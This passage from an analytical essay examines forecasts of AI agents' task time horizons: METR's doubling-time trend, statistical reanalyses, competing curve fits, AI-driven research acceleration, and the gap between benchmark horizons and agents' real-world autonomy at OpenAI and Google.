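Kinniment and colleagues extrapolated their trend to 200 hours in July 2027, which matches the 3.6-month row. Starting instead from GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour time horizon in November 2026 gives early August 2027, because reaching 200 hours takes 2.3 doublings, or 8.4 months. The date is much less certain than a single month suggests. From the same 40 hours, the ends of METR's interval give April and November 2027, and a return to seven-month doublings gives March 2028. The longest TH2 tasks are about 200 hours, so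 METR would need a new suite to confirm the result.

GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of "about one work week", or about 40 hours, can be compared with what the older doubling times predict for twelve months after Opus 4.5. A seven-month doubling time predicts 16 hours, a 4.3-month one 33 hours and a 3.6-month one 49 hours. Even if the change of task suite inflated Astra's result by half, the true value would be closer to 33 hours than to 16. The seven-month doubling time fits 2019 to 2025 well but underpredicts 2026.

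The founding paper's longer-range forecast, based on the older rate, looks too late. Kwa and colleagues projected that the horizon would reach one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, starting from one work week in November, it reaches one working month in early July 2027, about a year before the start of that range.

### Errors that tilt the line

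Errors that shift every model's horizon by about the same factor, including most errors in the human times, barely change the estimated doubling time. But the suite has too few long tasks, which causes errors that affect only the newest models' horizons, and these do change the doubling time.

In an analysis for METR, Barry tried other reasonable ways to fit the success curve. These mostly lowered the newest models' 50% horizons and affected older models less. Noise in the task lengths did not substantially affect 50% horizons for models before Opus 4.5. Both findings suggest the recent part of METR's trend is somewhat too steep.

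Correcting a model's horizon changes the doubling time more over a short period than over a long one. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 a little over 11 months later, the TH1.1 horizon rose from one hour to 12, a doubling every 3.2 months. If the horizon of Opus 4.6 were 35% shorter, the largest reduction under any of Barry's alternative curves, the doubling time would be 3.9 months. Barry also estimated a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.6 after correcting for noisy task lengths and leaving out the public tasks, and with that figure the doubling time would be 4.7 months. Over a decade, the same corrections would hardly matter. A forecaster who uses only the past year's models gets a more current rate but also takes on most of this error.

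### Is every doubling the same size?

People often take a constant doubling time to mean that AI improves at a constant pace. This is true only if each doubling of the horizon is an equal step in ability, an assumption Nguyen and Fithian tested in their October 2026 reanalysis of TH1.1.

METR's standard curve assumes that difficulty for AI rises by the same amount each time human time doubles. Nguyen and Fithian replaced that straight line with a spline, a smooth curve made of several pieces joined end to end, which could bend wherever the data required but never slope downwards. All the AI models share the same spline:

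log-odds of success = α − β f(log₂ t)

Here α is the model's ability, t is the human time, β is a slope shared by all models, and f converts human time into difficulty. The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. If f is a straight line, this is METR's curve with a shared slope.

They also fitted a fuller version based on item response theory. In this version, each task's difficulty combines the value that f predicts from its length, an amount shared by its task family, and an amount specific to the task. It also accounts for the tendency of repeated runs of one model on one task to give the same result.

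To compare the methods, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each method to four of them and predicted the results on the fifth. Both new versions beat the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the gain came from six models, mainly from the GPT-4 era, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of these models' new horizons fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves almost coincide.

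The gain comes from the band between two and 30 minutes, where f is almost flat. Suppose ability rises at a constant rate, which doubles the horizon every four months where f has its usual slope, and f is only a tenth as steep in the flat band. The horizon would then double every 12 days inside the band, going from two minutes to 30 in under seven weeks, and afterward go back to doubling every four months.

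METR's published chart has no such jump because METR forced a straight line through the flat band, which in effect meant plotting ability and labelling it in minutes. Nguyen and Fithian found this by taking the ability scores (α) from their fuller model, which don't depend on converting difficulty back into minutes, and rescaling them to fit on METR's chart. The scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons did.

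The straight trend on METR's chart is good evidence that models' ability on these tasks, measured in log-odds, has risen fairly steadily. It is weaker evidence that the length of task a model can do has grown exponentially at a constant rate, because the estimates in minutes are unreliable for models in the flat band. METR's TH1.1 trend starts in that band, with GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes.

Even steady growth in log-odds depends on a choice of scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody can say whether AI is "improving exponentially" without an interval scale, on which each unit is the same amount of improvement. Celsius is such a scale for temperature, but Lewis thinks none exists for AI capability. The objection is right about broad claims of accelerating intelligence, but it matters less to a question that resolves on METR's horizon, since the forecaster only has to predict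 that number.

For that forecaster, the bigger worry is how f behaves beyond 30 hours, the limit of TH1.1. Nguyen and Fithian see no a priori reason to expect the nearly straight relation to hold for longer tasks. If f is flat between 40 and 200 hours, horizons will rise sharply without unusual progress, and if it is steep there, they will seem to stall. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon*, a LessWrong post, argues that long problems are much easier to write than hard ones, which is a reason to expect flatness. A 200-hour task made of many routine steps could be little harder for an agent than a 40-hour one.

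### Curves that fit the past equally well

METR chose an exponential trend after finding that, for models from 2019 to March 2025, it fitted much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. METR also rejects an S-shaped trend that levels off, because it has seen no slowdown. The early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling.

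More recent data doesn't settle the question. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss fitted four shapes to the TH1.1 results and found that all four explained the past about equally well. The exponential gave a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% range 3.7 to 5.1). The table gives the average dates when three of the shapes reach two very long horizons. The fourth levels off and almost never reaches either.

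| Trend | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic (steadily accelerating) | November 2027 | December 2029 |

The exponential dates appear to count a month as about 730 calendar hours. METR counts it as 167 working hours, which the horizon would reach about nine months earlier at this rate. The choice of curve moves the date for a one-month horizon by less than a year, but the date for a 125-year horizon by two and a half years. Kwa replied that the alternatives would probably fit badly if Moss included models back to 2019, and guessed that an exponential or a slightly faster power law would fit best. Moss then added the older models and still found little difference in fit, although no smooth curve fit the bend in the trend around 2024 well.

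### The case for faster-than-exponential growth

The AI Futures Project argues that exponential growth can't last because an AI that matched people at everything would have an infinite horizon, since it would succeed at more than 80% of tasks of any length. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such an AI ever arrives, horizons must at some point grow faster than exponentially. Kwa, writing for METR, calls this a good argument.

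*AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* disputes it with reasoning close to Ord's half-life model, in which every extra step brings another chance of a fatal mistake. If that chance is 0.1% per minute of human working time, the 50% horizon is ln 2 / 0.001, or 693 minutes. Halving the chance doubles the horizon, so if the error rate halves every four months, the horizon grows only exponentially. It becomes infinite only if the error rate reaches zero. The post accepts that growth could outpace an exponential for a while if agents fail mainly because the tasks are too hard for them, rather than because they make mistakes along the way.

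The infinite-horizon argument also doesn't establish when the bend will come. Even if the argument is correct, the bend could wait until the horizon reaches 100 years, long after the dates most forecasters care about. The argument doesn't imply that ability will improve faster, either. If f flattens for long tasks, the horizon can accelerate towards infinity while ability rises at its usual pace.

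A more immediate argument is that AI systems now speed up AI research. The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated a roughly twofold speed-up at the company. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to three times. Using METR's guess that AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 to the power 0.8). Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) drew the boldest conclusion, that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

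Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Whether the acceleration compounds depends on a loop in which better AI supplies more research labour, which produces more research, which in turn produces better AI. Davidson (2026) examined each link in *Updates from METR report* and now thinks better AI adds far more labour than expected. A twofold speed-up also rules out the strongest version of the view that computing power for experiments limits research. But that limit could still apply a little later, which Davidson always considered more plausible, so runaway growth is "far from inevitable".

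The horizon data neither confirms nor refutes such a loop. A drop in the doubling time from seven months to 3.6 is already roughly a twofold acceleration, so a forecaster who halves the 3.6 months to account for AI's help may be counting the same effect twice. However, much of that drop dates from 2024, when models with horizons of minutes could have contributed little to research. If the loop had grown strong during 2026, the doubling time should have fallen below its level since 2024. It did not, but METR's interval is wide enough that a large change could go undetected, and the chart excludes companies' unreleased models.

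### One parameter, two decades

The AI Futures Project's model represents faster growth with a number, d, which sets how much effort each doubling of the horizon takes relative to the one before. If d is 1, every doubling takes the same effort. If d is 0.9, each takes 90% as much effort as the last, so the horizon becomes infinite after a finite amount of effort.

If effort translated directly into time, with T as the duration of the first doubling, n doublings would take:

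T × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

If T is four months, ten doublings take 40 months when d is 1, 28 months when d is 0.92 and 21 months when d is 0.85. If d is below 1, dⁿ approaches zero as n grows, and the total time approaches T / (1 − d). When d is 0.92, infinitely many doublings would take 50 months. The actual model applies d to effective compute, so its dates also depend on how fast companies add computing power and improve their algorithms.

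Kwa reports that changing d can move the forecast for the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050. Dates for superintelligence are just as sensitive, according to *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon*. Raising d from 0.92 to 1, with the model's other settings at their defaults, delays superintelligence from July 2034 to some time after 2045. With inputs chosen to produce a 2027 scenario, raising d from 0.85 to 1 delays it from December 2027 to November 2034.

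METR's data can't determine d precisely. In the simplified version above, the first three doublings take 12 months if d is 1 and 11.1 months if d is 0.92. That difference of less than a month is too small to detect when the interval for the doubling time itself runs from 2.1 to 4.9 months. A date from the model therefore mostly reflects the user's prior belief about d, and anyone quoting one should also give the value of d used.

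### The case for a slowdown

Rein thinks of the trend as closer to an economic model than to a benchmark result. Companies compete to train better models, and spending on training has probably grown exponentially alongside the horizons. If the growth in spending caused the growth in horizons, horizons would grow more slowly once the economy could no longer finance ever larger data centres.

Part of the faster growth since 2024 may also be a one-off. Companies have greatly expanded reinforcement learning, which began as a small part of training. A company that raises it from 1% of its computing budget to 50% increases it 50-fold without buying more chips, but can then double it only once more without a larger budget. Davidson attributes some of the recent speed-up to reinforcement learning making progress easier, rather than to greater research effort. But ryan_greenblatt noted that the large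 expansions before August 2025 had not produced any very large jumps, so their end might not produce a large drop either.

The cost of running agents could become another limit. At the time of Rein's interview in September 2025, METR allowed an agent about eight million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. On long tasks, this still cost at most a tenth as much as paying a qualified person. Rein expected very long tasks to become expensive as models learned to make better use of more computation. METR would then have to report costs alongside success rates, because a time horizon measured without regard to cost would be less informative.

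A slowdown would take a while to show up in METR's figures. Suppose the record horizon is 40 hours in November 2026 and then goes back to doubling every seven months. By July 2027 it would be about 88 hours, compared with 187 if it had kept doubling every 3.6 months. That difference, roughly a factor of two, is within the usual margin of error for a single horizon.

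## Has horizon growth drifted from real-world autonomy?

METR's horizon could double on schedule for years while agents' ability to finish real jobs improved much more slowly. Showing such drift requires evidence that the ratio between agents' horizons on METR's tasks and at work is changing. A shorter horizon at work isn't enough, because a forecaster can correct for a constant ratio.

Like a fixed penalty for messiness, a constant gap delays every forecast by the same amount, about 16 months for a 20-fold gap at 3.6 months per doubling. With drift the delay itself keeps growing. If the horizon doubles every M months on METR's tasks and every W months at work, the ratio after t months is:

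ratio(t) = ratio(0) × 2^(t/M − t/W)

With M at 3.6 months and W at five, a 20-fold gap grows to 38-fold after a year and 73-fold after two.

Data from one date can establish a gap, as long as both horizons describe the same model at the same success rate, in hours of the same kind of person's time. Showing drift requires comparing the horizons at several dates, with the same rules each time for choosing tasks and judging success. The comparisons also need to cover a long period, because the ratio in the example roughly doubles in a year, a change no larger than the ordinary error in a single METR horizon.

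### OpenAI's data on its own staff

The most detailed figures on real work come from OpenAI's research organisation, where staff hand tasks to coding agents throughout the day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company measures the results. An AI agent judges whether each task succeeded, where some ground truth exists. OpenAI groups the tasks by an estimate of how long a human would take. It leaves out tasks with an uncertain outcome, and any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

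Success rates generally rose from January to July across several task lengths. But over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, so many of these successes don't count as real-world autonomy. OpenAI also announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can, "under human direction", carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

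OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, updated the figures through October. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes the main result, 46% on tasks of two to four hours, as work that agents completed without anyone stepping in.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
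| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These four percentages are enough to estimate a rough horizon. On a logarithmic scale, the middle of the shorter band is 2.8 hours and the middle of the longer one is 5.7 hours, one doubling apart. In October, the log-odds of success fell by 0.46 over that doubling. Extending the curve at that slope gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours. METR's 50% horizon for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, published the same month as the report, was about one work week. If staff mostly used models about as capable as Astra, METR's horizon was about 18 times as long as the horizon in their own work.

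The figure of 18 is uncertain for several reasons. Suppose the classifier marks 32 of 100 tasks as successes, 38 as failures and 30 as uncertain. OpenAI would leave out the uncertain tasks and report a success rate of 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. The classifier may also be too generous. Automatic tests had this problem, since maintainers rejected about half of the code that passed them.

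The unit is a bigger problem, because METR measures how long tasks take a newcomer to the project. If OpenAI's estimates are for a researcher who already knows the code, its tasks would be longer in METR's units. In METR's own repository, newcomers needed about 75 minutes more than maintainers. Adding 75 minutes to 2.2 hours gives about 3.5 hours, which shrinks the gap from 18-fold to 12-fold. That adjustment comes from only four issues in one repository, but it shows how much the gap depends on whose time OpenAI is estimating.

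Success also varies widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. A single time horizon can't describe both results. An organisation could already delegate most of the overnight monitoring of its training runs to agents, but it would still have to write most of its new inference code itself.

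This variation also makes the trend harder to interpret. If agents did only these two kinds of work, raising the share of run checks from 10% to 40% would lift the overall success rate from 30% to 47%, even if agents got no better at either. Something like this may have happened, since OpenAI reported in September that monitoring runs was one of the uses that had grown most since January. The Rundown AI also notes that better choices about what to delegate could explain part of the rise from March to October.

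Staff can also shift the mix in the other direction. Researchers who trust an agent more will give it vaguer and harder tasks, some of which would take a person no longer than before. OpenAI reports that its researchers delegate more complex work over time. When the mix shifts this way, the success rate understates how much agents have improved. The published percentages don't show which effect is larger.

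### How Naam gets to 33 and 41

Naam uses OpenAI's data and similar data from Google to argue that METR's chart is badly misleading about both AI's current abilities and how fast they are growing. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's results are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam is a writer and investor who may have a financial interest in how people judge AI's prospects, but anyone can check most of the arithmetic.

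METR had no published horizon for most of the models in question, so Naam uses an estimated conversion to turn their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which pools many benchmarks, into METR's 80% horizon. Naam then works out the task length at which agents inside each company succeed 80% of the time, and divides one by the other.

The internal horizons can be calculated from another pair of ratios in the same essay. For 1 September 2026, the conversion puts the best model's 80% horizon at 26.7 hours, which Naam gives as 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Dividing by these ratios gives 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. The table assumes these internal figures are the same throughout the essay and uses them to calculate the horizons behind Naam's other ratios. The last row adds METR's own measurement from May.

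| 80% horizon compared with internal work | Length | Ratio to OpenAI's 12 min | Ratio to Google's 9 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI conversion for the companies' own models | 6 to 7 h | 33 | 41 |
| AI 2027 scenario | 17 to 22 h | 111 | 114 |
| ECI conversion for the best model, 1 September | 26.7 h | 133 | 177 |
| METR's measurement of Claude Mythos Preview, May | 3.1 h | 15 | 21 |

OpenAI's figure of 12 minutes looks about right. Extending the October curve for tasks of two to eight hours to an 80% success rate gives 16 minutes, which is close for a calculation from two percentages.

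Google's figures come from its model card for Gemini 4 Argon, released in October. Two companies with internal horizons of about ten minutes are better evidence of a gap than one. How much better depends on whether Google selected tasks and judged success the way OpenAI did, which can't be determined from the ratios. Naam's claim about growth relies on OpenAI's data, so Google's figures support only the existence of a gap.

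The ratios of 133 and 177 are much less credible than those of 33 and 41. They compare the best model from any company with the models that OpenAI's and Google's staff were using. They also rely on the 26.7-hour estimate, which implies implausibly fast growth since METR's measurement in May. At TH1.1's doubling time, that growth corresponds to about 15 points on the ECI in under four months, whereas Epoch AI found that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

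The conversion is more reliable for the companies' own models. GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon of about 40 hours would correspond to an 80% horizon of 7.3 hours if the ratio between the two horizons were the same as for GPT-5. That is close to the six to seven hours on which Naam's figures of 33 and 41 are based. So the choice of index, which Naam's critics objected to, doesn't explain the gap.

The comparison is weakest at the 80% threshold because some staff requests are impossible. An agent may lack permission to open a file, or the experiment may depend on a machine that is down. METR looks for broken tasks and repairs or removes them, but a company's logs contain whatever people typed. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to the essay. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent must succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With a slope of 0.6, that makes the 80% horizon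 five times shorter, but the 50% horizon only 1.5 times shorter. Impossible requests would then shorten the 80% horizon fivefold even if agents were no worse at feasible work than METR's curve predicts, which would reduce the 33-fold gap to about sevenfold.

Whose time is counted also matters more at 80%. If the extra 75 minutes from METR's repository applied, a task that takes an OpenAI researcher 12 minutes might take a newcomer nearly an hour and a half, and the gap would fall from 33-fold to less than five-fold. Neither the share of impossible requests nor the extra time for newcomers is known at OpenAI, so it would be wrong to apply both corrections in full and conclude that the gap has vanished. But forecasters should not treat 33 as a measured constant either, and the 50% comparison, at 12 to 18 times, is safer to use.

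A gap of that size is consistent with METR's expectation that horizons across all economically valuable tasks will "range over several orders of magnitude". The gap can also be in the opposite direction, as it was on the very precisely specified software jobs Cotra cited, including porting a giant game.

### Is the gap growing?

Naam makes the stronger claim that the gap widens every month. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly than either AI 2027 or extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. If the gap is widening, dividing METR's horizon by a constant will give forecasts that are too early by a growing margin.

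The March and October percentages provide a test of this, although they cover a longer period. The table converts them into horizons in two ways. One lets the slope of the success curve differ between the two months, and the other fixes it at 0.6, the average on METR's own tasks.

| Calculation | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon, slope free | 51 min | 2.2 h | 5.0 months |
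| 80% horizon, slope free | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |
| 50% horizon, slope 0.6 | 40 min | 2.5 h | 3.6 months |
| 80% horizon, slope 0.6 | 8 min | 31 min | 3.6 months |

Whether OpenAI's internal horizon shows drift depends on whether the slope is fixed or free when fitting the same four numbers. With the slope fixed, the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the same as METR's November estimate, so there is no drift, and the 80% horizon has nearly quadrupled. With the slope free, the 50% horizon doubles every five months, just outside METR's interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months. The gap is much wider at 80%, where the horizon has hardly moved.

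Success rates on short tasks would narrow this down, because they show where the curve crosses 80%. OpenAI groups its tasks into several lengths, so Naam's slow growth at 80% probably reflects short tasks on which success has barely improved. That could be because agents are still unreliable in practice, or because some requests are impossible. If about a fifth of ten-minute requests fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's ability, the 80% horizon stays at around ten minutes however good the agent becomes, while the 50% horizon keeps growing.

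The comparison also lacks measured horizons from METR, which did not publish new ones on a consistent suite in both June and October. Naam therefore compares measured work with a projected line. If the projection rises too fast, the gap appears to widen even when METR's true horizon and the horizon at work grow at the same rate. The conversion from ECI seems to produce a projection that rises too fast, at least for the best models. AI 2027 is an even worse stand-in for METR's trend, because its curve accelerates and the horizon had already fallen behind it.

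METR's own evidence comes from Kinniment and colleagues, who found that agents do worse on costlier tasks than on cheaper ones that take people equally long. Horizons on the costlier tasks are closer to those OpenAI reports, but doubling times were similar for the two groups, as they would be if the gap were constant. Because METR chose the tasks, changes in how staff delegate can't explain this pattern. It doesn't settle the matter for OpenAI, because a costly test task still lacks much of what makes a colleague's request difficult, such as an unstated purpose.

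A company could run a much better test with the records it already has. It would take random samples of the tasks that staff delegated in March and in October, restore the files as they were, and give every task to both March's and October's models. Blind reviewers would judge the results, and people who know the code would time themselves on a few dozen of the tasks. The improvement on a fixed set of tasks would show how much better the models had become, and the difference between March's and October's tasks would show how delegation had changed. If METR ran the same two models on one of its suites, the growth rate on the company's tasks could be compared directly with the growth rate on METR's. The main difficulty is that some research tasks depend on live systems that no one can restore.

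### Do faster researchers mean more autonomous AI?

Horizons at work are hard to measure, so forecasters also look at whether AI makes people more productive. In an early trial, METR had experienced developers work on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task. The AI models of early 2025 slowed the developers down by 19%. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* compares this result with the exponential growth in horizons. The best model of the time had a 50% horizon of about an hour. So the gap between METR's tasks and ordinary work already existed in early 2025, before most of the growth on METR's chart.

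In METR's February 2026 update, developers who had returned from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, although neither result was clearly different from zero. METR thought the true speed-up was larger, because some developers had become unwilling to do certain tasks without AI and kept those tasks out of the trial. OpenAI's data has a similar selection problem, but the tasks missing from METR's trial were the ones best suited to AI.

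The change from a slowdown to a probable speed-up is in the direction expected from growing horizons. The change doesn't show whether the gap stayed constant, because a percentage of time saved doesn't convert into a horizon. For example, a developer who spends most of the day reviewing an agent's work may save no time until the agent is reliable enough to review less closely, and then save a great deal.

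The roughly twofold speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic is a more dramatic case. The public evidence comes mainly from the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to The Rundown AI, progress on the index's clearly defined tasks ran at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But METR had no controlled experiment to show how much of the increase was due to AI.

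Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, argues that researchers must be sped up far more than twofold for overall progress to double. Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better algorithms, so if AI speeds up only the algorithms, they must improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so labour must increase by a factor of 4 to 9 (the square of 2 to 3). Cotra raises this to about tenfold because ideas get harder to find, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelvefold.

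If those figures are roughly right, AI is extremely useful in at least one real workplace, which counts against the view that METR's chart no longer reflects practical work at all. But the public part of the evidence is an index of benchmark scores, so it can't independently confirm that benchmark scores track what agents do at work. The figures also don't establish autonomy, because Cotra's picture of a tenfold speed-up still includes a human researcher, who gets through ten days of work in one.

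An agent can save a researcher most of the work on a task without being able to complete it alone. Suppose an agent attempting a three-hour task always makes two mistakes, each of which takes a researcher five minutes to fix. The researcher spends ten minutes on the task instead of three hours, an 18-fold reduction, but the agent's unaided success rate is zero. If a later model makes neither mistake, its unaided success rate rises to 100%, while the researcher saves only another ten minutes.

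Conversely, an agent may do part of a job entirely alone and barely speed up the whole. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and the rest can't go any faster, even instant coding can only double the researcher's output, and coding ten times as fast multiplies it by 1.8. A comment on Kwa's post about researcher uplift at Anthropic describes such a case, in which faster coding lets people test more product ideas, but they find good ones about as often as before. Kwa's conclusions about uplift are a personal opinion, and others at METR disagree with them.

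Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a measure closer to autonomy than the time horizon, the share of AI research and development that AI performs itself. According to The Rundown AI, Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Such a steep rise is hard to reconcile with stagnation in real work. However, an AI system "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude supplied some of the ratings. In one case, Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. That would count as leading, but whether it counts as autonomy depends on how often the engineer rejects such fixes.

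OpenAI's reports describe the same division of labour. In October, the average researcher's agents ran for a combined 5.7 eight-hour workdays each day, and the median researcher used $2,400 worth of computation a day at list prices. Agents have taken over some of the help people used to give one another. Posts to one of the main technical support channels fell, and one team stopped holding its help sessions. But high-level planning made up only a minimal share of what agents wrote between January and August, and researchers still complained in interviews about agents' research judgment. When asked about ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited people. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights.

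OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents. The median answer was 40%, which suggests that the typical respondent found agents useful but didn't think they could do the whole job. Repeating the question every year would be a crude but easy check on METR's trend, because it concerns how far agents can replace people rather than how much they speed up work.

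The published horizon may lag behind what agents do inside AI companies. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when internal models are included. METR's chart includes only public models, so if companies keep their best models to themselves for longer, autonomy inside those companies could grow faster than the chart shows. Forecasters usually worry about the opposite drift, in which the horizon grows faster than real-world autonomy.

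### Undecided, but with limits

A large gap between METR's horizon and unaided work is well established, at least for AI research at OpenAI. It is unclear whether the gap is growing. Naam's evidence for rapid drift rests on the 80% horizon, which impossible requests could hold down, and on a projected benchmark line. The evidence for no drift is not strong either. It consists mainly of METR's similar doubling times on more expensive tasks and a calculation from four percentages that is valid only if the slope of the success curve stayed the same. Mild drift is plausible because companies can most easily train on tasks that a program can score.

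For forecasts at 50% success, the disagreement matters less than the size of the gap. Starting from an internal horizon of 2.2 hours in October 2026, agents need 4.2 more doublings to succeed at half of the week-long tasks that OpenAI's researchers would give them. They would reach that point in January 2028 if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and in July 2028 if it doubles every five months. Someone who took METR's figure at face value would conclude that agents already succeed at half of these tasks.

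At 80% success the uncertainty is far greater. If the internal horizon is 31 minutes and doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches eight hours around the end of 2027. If it is 16 minutes and doubles every 19 months, it gets there in 2034. Both projections fit the percentages OpenAI published for tasks of two to eight hours.
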